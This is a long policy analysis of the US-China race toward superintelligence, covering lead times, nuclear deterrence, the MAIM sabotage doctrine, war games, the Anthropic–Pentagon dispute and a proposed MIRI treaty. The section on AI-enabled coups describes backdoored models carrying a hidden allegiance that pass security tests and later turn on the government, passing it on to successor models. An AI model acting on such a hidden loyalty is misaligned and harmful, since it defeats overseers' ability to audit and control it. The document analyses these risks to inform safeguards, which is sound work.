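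Making copying harder lengthens the lead. If better security raised the copying time from eight months to twelve, America's lead would grow by four months without it training anything sooner. This is why some people who want America to stay ahead care more about security than speed, and why Aschenbrenner preferred a slower programme that kept its secrets to a faster one that didn't. To guard against distillation, companies can check who their customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of questions, or keep their best models to themselves. Holding a model back stops distillation but doesn't prevent theft, which needs separate defences.

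The same reasoning weakens the main objection to slowing down. A follower that only copied could never overtake the leader and would have to slow down whenever the leader did, but Amodei's critics in Washington assume that China would continue at full speed if America slowed down.

Real Chinese companies copy, but they also do original research, which would continue during an American pause. Speed also matters because, if American AI improves twice as fast, a rival that is eight months behind faces twice as large a gap in ability. Someone who expects a fast intelligence explosion could accept everything about copying and still want to hurry, because eight months might be enough to win. That defence relies on the strong form of the fourth premise, and it doesn't help anyone who wants the lead for safety, because faster progress leaves less time to study each model.

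### The lead that the racing view needs

The versions of the racing view in which winning is meant to lead to safety require leads of very different lengths. The table compares those leads with a gap of four to eight months, on the assumption that China doesn't slow down.

| Plan | Time needed for safety | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's example of a delay during the intelligence explosion | 6 months | Between 2 months behind China and 2 months ahead |
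| The extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 20 months behind |
| Lifland's estimate of what would make the risk very small | Many years | Years behind |

Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years, which would have left ample room for his six-month delay. At the measured gap, the same delay would risk losing the lead. Amodei's plan works only if America also slows China down. Anthropic indirectly acknowledges the shortfall by describing the current lead as at least "several months" and calling for policies that would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

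The table omits Altman's 2024 case for democratic AI because he never said how long a lead democracies need. If the aim is to win customers, Leavy's figures on Chinese open-weight models matter more than the gap in months. By that measure, America is already behind in part of the market.

Uncertainty about the size of the gap is as much of a problem as the gap itself. Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead. In the spring of 2026, that rule would have allowed a delay of eight months on CAISI's figures and two on DeepSeek's. The six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next model fit within either estimate, and so would a 14-day waiting period. Fear of China is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral one-year pause, but a poor one to the delays that American companies have tried.

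## Would the first to superintelligence gain decisive power?

China's best public models are about four to eight months behind America's. Whether such a short lead could decide who rules the world depends on how fast the leader could turn better AI into military power. The leader would have to invent new weapons, build and deploy them in large numbers, and use them to overcome its rival's nuclear forces, all before the rival caught up.

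*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of advantage a country might gain. With "subnuclear dominance", it could use cyberweapons or drones to beat other countries, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat nuclear-armed rivals as well. Only the monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage, so much of the dispute is about nuclear weapons.

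### From an idea to a working weapon

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion in which AI would do ten years of research in one. If weapons research sped up as much, an eight-month lead would be worth nearly seven years of normal progress, and a four-month lead a little over three. Both are far less than the 20 to 30 years separating the two sides in his Gulf War example. Research would have to run 30 times as fast as normal for an eight-month lead to be worth 20 years.

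The lead might also grow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country that fully automated AI research could leap far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. But AI research happens on computers, while weapons research also needs physical experiments, such as testing new materials and flying new missiles. Automating research would not shorten a test flight.

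In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks the delays after the invention matter even more. Even if AI came up with a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details on which parts of the government disagree, and train units to use the drones. Fearon concludes that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient.

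A slow arms industry could cancel a lead in research. Suppose America designs a weapon eight months before China does but takes 36 months to build and deploy it, while China takes 24. China would have the weapon in service four months before America. Amodei had a similar worry about Chinese factories. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories. That would help, but the robots would also have to be manufactured. A frightened government might also help by cutting its own procedures, as governments do in wartime.

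### Invention or diffusion

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power by spreading a technology widely, which is a reason to doubt that reaching superintelligence first would be decisive. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. It had many more ordinary engineers who could put the machines to use.

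If AI follows that pattern, having the best model a few months early matters less than how many companies, laboratories and army units use a good one. Katzke and Futerman agree that the leader might gain no decisive military advantage if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists but still finds that it would not automatically bring dominance, because it would have to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives and sometimes might not.

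The historical argument is weaker for superintelligence, which could supply the skilled labor whose scarcity slowed the spread of earlier technologies such as machine tools. Superintelligence might therefore spread in years instead of decades. Even then, its spread would mainly make a country richer and better armed, and such a country could still be unable to defeat a nuclear power.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

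Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to launch a second strike, so that a country hit by a surprise nuclear attack could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could give a state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

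Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads and has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. An AI-driven economic boom would not change that. A country could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or by stopping nearly every one that survived.

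Both are hard because the attacker must succeed almost every time. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. It also can't rehearse, so it would be relying on an untested estimate of its chance of success. Fearon cites Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

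Fearon thinks missile defence is even less promising. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

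Pimpale (2026) makes the opposite case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that submarines and mobile launchers have survived because finding them all would cost too much, and that AI could lower the cost. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Lasers on satellites could find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites could track mobile launchers on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any remaining missiles. He also notes that missiles have become much more accurate, so an attacker could use smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

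Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example of what this would mean assumes a hundredfold fall. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor drops from $10 million to $100,000, so defence goes from costing more than attack to costing less. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and a few cheap decoys would make defence cost more than attack again.

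Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing the rockets more cheaply. He partly answers this by arguing that engineering also accounts for most of the price of many components. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

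Pimpale shows that nuclear deterrence could fail if one country stayed far ahead for years. His argument doesn't extend to a lead of months, because the satellites, drones and interceptors it relies on would take years to build and a rival would see many of them going up. Fearon's case is stronger over that shorter period, but he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, and he takes no position on AI that pursues its own goals.

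### What a frightened rival might do

Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a rival will act on what it believes about superintelligence, whether or not the belief is true. A disarming strike may be technically impossible, but fear of one could still start a war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to explain why nuclear powers have held back from attacking each other. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of preparing it. The strike breaks even when

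πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, winning would have to be worth 10,000 to justify a strike with a 1% chance of success. If the chance is 90%, winning needs to be worth only about 12. Hidden submarines deter a strike by keeping π, its chance of success, low.

The paper argues that nothing similar restrains countries in an AGI race. The winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate, so holding back would make nobody safer. But this assumes the strong form of the fourth premise, and if Fearon is right, the loser still has its missiles after the race.

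A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that the risk of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country's lead to last. Aschenbrenner wants American officials to believe all of this. If Chinese officials believed it too, they could see an overwhelming American lead as what Bauschard calls "a closing window". Americans might react the same way to a Chinese lead. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

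Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that America risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. An obvious intelligence explosion in a rival country might frighten a government at least as much.

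### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to turn that fear into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If each government expects this, none should attempt such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

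A government that wanted to sabotage the project could start by spying on it, then use insiders or hackers to spoil its training runs in ways that looked like ordinary faults. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

This can keep the peace only if governments can see what their rivals are doing, stop it, and keep the conflict from growing. People dispute whether governments can do each of these.

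**Visibility.** Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that, under MAIM, security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. Aschenbrenner wants the opposite, with laboratories secured against Chinese spies. That would make MAIM less stable, but a country that left its laboratories open for the sake of MAIM could have its lead stolen.

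David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most forecasts, this would take months to years.

**Ability to strike.** Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But companies might spread training over many sites, and an attack achieves little once a finished model has been copied elsewhere. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that such plans assume AI progress will pass through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to deterrence, warn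 that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

To control escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. It proposes fully automated AI research as the line that should trigger sabotage. Critics answer that a company can approach such a line in small steps. OpenAI's research, for example, already relies heavily on AI agents. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be before it retaliated, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

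*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, such as an unmistakable act to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the objection but makes the plan less reassuring, because pre-emption sometimes has to be carried out, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

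Analysts at RAND raised the simpler problem that a country loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow the country down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and might also steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but a delay falls short of the stalemate promised in the original paper.

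Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that America would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. The estimates are one person's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail even if every step is more likely than not. Still, a 25% chance that it works is far too high for a racing government to ignore.

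### What players do in war games

No government has faced this choice yet, so researchers have asked people to act it out. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which typically four teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. The companies usually race, and often tell governments that safety matters while neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time.

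*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which players advised the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought coming first would bring a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

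Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios at RAND in a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. These exercises are better evidence of how advisers reason than of what governments would do, since players in a two-hour game face no real losses. In Two Moonshots the players also only advised Washington, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to their advice. Still, the result fits the RAND study of preventive attack, because in both cases people are more willing to take risks when they believe the first country wins everything.

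### The dilemma for the racing view

If superintelligence would give its first owner decisive power, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. Otherwise, a country can come second and survive. The case for racing depends on the advantage being so large that losing is intolerable, but also on the other side accepting its loss without attacking.

Defenders of racing could hope that China won't believe superintelligence brings decisive power until it is too late, but Katzke and Futerman point out that America would then have no need to hurry. A more convincing defence is that China might believe it and still be too afraid of American nuclear weapons to bomb a data centre. But China could still use hackers and saboteurs to slow America down, using up the time America had hoped to spend on safety.

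Coming second could still be very damaging. If China had better drones and cyberweapons, it might take Taiwan, even if it could never safely invade the United States. That justifies spending a great deal on defence, but not accepting a substantial risk of losing control of AI.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making sure that coming first is not decisive. America would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country developed them. Hidden submarines and secure command systems would then protect America from a Chinese lead of a few months, and China could do the same. The plan conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable. They fear that a rival would see large-scale fortification of data centres as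 preparation for a bid for dominance.

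## Would an American victory keep power in democratic hands?

Suppose America builds superintelligence first, keeps it under control and avoids a war on the way. The fifth premise of the racing argument, that a democratic leader would be safer than an authoritarian one, still has to hold. "Democratic" can mean at least three things here:

- **Democratic origin.** Companies in a democracy build the AI.
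- **Democratic control.** Voters, or the people they elect, decide how anyone may use it.
- **Wide access.** Many people can use it, instead of one government or company.

An AI can have democratic origin, democratic control or wide access without having the other two. A Californian company could build a system that only its directors control and only the army uses. In his case for democratic AI, as Stan summarises it, Altman promises democratic origin and wide access but doesn't address control.

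| | Democratic origin | Democratic control | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, though it also builds data centres abroad | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Free chatbot and some open-weight models; the best models stay closed |
| Anthropic | Yes | A trust can choose most of the directors | Sells widely, but gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations at first |
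| US government | Yes | Voters elect it, but it has made much of its AI policy through orders and contracts | Promotes exports to most countries and restricts them to China |

The companies do worst on control. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but the public can't enforce it, and OpenAI's newer principles leave out one of the Charter's promises. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an experimental model, and OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, but neither company agreed to be bound by the answers.

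Elected officials have had more effect. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before letting it reorganise in October 2025. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. So democratic control doesn't require new laws if officials are willing to use existing ones.

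### Why an American lead might still be better

The best argument for preferring an American lead is that Americans have ways to correct their government's mistakes. Voters can remove it, judges can overrule it, and reporters can publish what it wants to hide. In 2025, the Senate refused to block state AI laws, even though the White House and much of the industry wanted them blocked.

China has no competitive national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2018 it abolished presidential term limits. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Police in the region have used a data system that, according to Human Rights Watch, flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core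 socialist values". Better AI would make this kind of repression cheaper, since the state would need fewer people to carry out surveillance.

This argument requires only that American institutions be more likely than Chinese ones to stop an abuse of power, and on the present record they clearly are. But these institutions rely on people, and superintelligence could make many of those people unnecessary.

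### Replacing the people who can refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. He needed their help, but many of them were reluctant to use force. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines what would happen if leaders no longer needed such help. It describes three routes by which AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

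1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He no longer has to persuade anyone to support a coup.
2. **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project, or somebody with enough access to it, trains a hidden allegiance into its models. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government. If AI designs the next generation of AI, each model could pass the allegiance on.
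3. **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in government get abilities that nobody else has, in weapons design, hacking, persuasion or strategy, and use them to gain power until they can take control.

The study recommends different safeguards for each route. Against open loyalty, rules should require government AI to obey the law rather than an individual, and forbid any AI to help with a coup. Against secret loyalty, outsiders should audit models and how companies train them, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Against exclusive access, companies should share their most powerful systems with several parties, such as other branches of government, and tell them what the systems can do.

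The study carefully describes what could happen, but there is no record of such coups from which to estimate how likely one is. All three routes assume AI that reliably obeys somebody. This complicates the case for racing, because the lead is supposed to provide time to solve alignment, and solving it would make a coup easier.

A long lead held by one project also makes the exclusive-access route easier. Several companies with similar capabilities protect against a coup, since none could overpower the rest. Aschenbrenner's merged project would have more time for safety, but far fewer people outside it could resist it. He counted on officers' refusal of illegal orders as one restraint on the project, and the open-loyalty route replaces those officers.

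### The data centres in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run the computing and sell the services. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

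A week later OpenAI announced its part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that Oracle would help operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. That November the Commerce Department approved far fewer for G42, the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors.

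The American government argued that the Gulf would buy AI from somebody, and that an American supplier was better than Huawei. The Emirates promised to protect the chips from diversion and to bring their security rules closer to America's. The deal was the first partnership in OpenAI's program OpenAI for Countries.

The Emirates ban political parties. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of government critics. The project is democratic in origin and may widen access to AI, but the people who live there will have no say in how their rulers use the technology. OpenAI's 2025 definition of democratic AI ruled out governments using AI to control their citizens. An American operator might be able to refuse a request for that kind of use, though refusing is harder when the government making the request also controls the site.

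Aschenbrenner had opposed this kind of deal in *Situational Awareness*. He feared that a Middle Eastern dictatorship could steal the model weights or seize the buildings. Some members of Congress were more worried about chips leaking to China.

The deal also raised doubts about how Washington had reached its decision. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that, two weeks before the chip agreement, an investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon had committed to using $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a company owned largely by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

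Anthropic has taken Gulf money as well. Amodei told staff in a July 2025 memo, which Wired published, that he wasn't thrilled about enriching dictators but that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. In February 2026, MGX, an Emirati firm that had already invested in OpenAI, helped lead an investment round in Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the defence department

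The most direct test so far of who decides how the American government uses AI also came that February. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for that use had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

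On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one threat and Claude as essential to it in the other.

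Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence work. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defending the country, but said current models were too unreliable to power them. He objected to domestic surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

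The government saw Anthropic as trying to overrule elected leaders. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, though the military and some others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also accused it of wanting an approval role in operations and of growing hostile through the press.

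#### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Michael explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called. On 4 March, after approving the finding of danger, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

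The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties on the one it had rejected.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the challenge to the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law. In April the court had refused to suspend that designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

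On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't written to cover the kind of risk posed by a supplier that openly enforces its own limits.

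At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry, but it applies to any AI. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

Both rulings still stood in November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

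#### Who was defending democratic control?

Both the government and Anthropic could claim to be on the side of democracy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case in its most reasonable form, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier on which missions depend should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Amodei is unelected, and a country whose army needed a chief executive's permission to act would not be very democratic.

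But "lawful" covers whatever Congress hasn't yet forbidden, and Congress has not decided whether AI may analyse purchased data about the whole population. Without a law on this, the limits had to come from either a company's terms or an official's discretion. The punishment also went well beyond choosing a different supplier. If a company can lose its dealings with every defence contractor for criticising the government's use of AI, other companies will be less willing to speak up, and voters will hear less about what they are supposed to be controlling.

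The dispute also tested one of Forethought's safeguards, which is to have several suppliers. This protects a government against a company whose models have hidden loyalties, but it doesn't protect the public against the government. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the department on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic.

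OpenAI (2026) listed three limits in that agreement as well: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* found this perplexing, because the first two look like the demands that had just caused Anthropic's deal to fail. One difference is that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". Another, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, is that its models will run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates, so the company can check for itself that nobody violates the limits.

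If those checks work, they are stronger than Anthropic's. The limits on Claude were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked it. But The Intercept (2026) observed that the public has to take OpenAI's word for its protections. A promise that only the company and the department can inspect does little for democratic control, even if both are sincere.

The case still favours America in the comparison with China. Anthropic sued its own government during a war and won in one court, with support from retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. In China, regulators halted the share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant Group in 2020, days after he criticised them, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. But the American courts disagreed with each other and took about six months to reach their first final ruling, a period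 in which Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would produce several years of ordinary progress.

### Do Americans want this race?

If democratic control means doing what voters want, the race itself has weak support. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The survey may overstate support for limits, because the institute campaigns for them and few people would oppose requiring proof of safety.

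In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and nine percent chose speed. The survey is a useful check because Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership in technology.

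Neither question mentioned China. In polls that do mention it, such as the New Majority Project's, support for speed is higher, but limits still have more support. Americans seem to want to win without taking many risks, which is roughly what Amodei promises them. None of the pollsters asked how much risk of losing control Americans would accept to keep China from getting superintelligence first, though their government may face that choice.

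### People without a vote

Most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. Rendall and colleagues write that if superintelligence gave its first owner decisive power, it could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. Other governments, which now answer to no higher authority, would then answer to one that their citizens could not vote out.

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median was 53% for the European Union, which has no company at the front of the race, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States is more trusted than China, but it hardly has a public mandate. In Britain, one of America's closest allies, a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025 found that 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans. Control AI, which campaigns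 for such a ban, paid for the poll.

Advocates of an American lead offer these countries a share of the benefits. Amodei's entente would reward those that support it, and OpenAI's export tiers would give most of them plenty of chips. Both plans would widen access but leave the decisions in America. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted in their defence contracts also treat foreigners differently. They forbid mass surveillance of Americans, or "domestic" surveillance, but allow any surveillance of a Kenyan or a German that American law permits.

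## Could rivals agree to slow down instead?

The most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. A few companies design them, a few factories make them, and most end up in data centres that are very hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore describes computing power as one of the most promising things for inspectors to check.

Under an agreement based on chips, the United States and China would each need to see enough of the other's computers to know that nobody was about to build superintelligence, but they wouldn't need to like each other. Both have a reason to want this, since an AI that escaped in either country would threaten both. In the trust dilemma, with a 20% chance of losing control, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same, and inspections could give it that confidence.

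In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement did not specify how governments would enforce a ban.

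### The MIRI treaty

A month later, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty meant to fill that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
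| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would have forbidden it. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could have more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it.

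The same progress would weaken the rule on small groups of chips. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. After three years of threefold annual improvements, they could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought nearly two years' worth of improvement at once.

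The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and both countries would also use their own spies. The treaty would eventually have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could take other steps to disrupt the violators' work, and that wording leaves room for sabotage or force.

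The ban would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the ban would mean giving up America's lead and many of AI's benefits, and that no government is ready to sign it.

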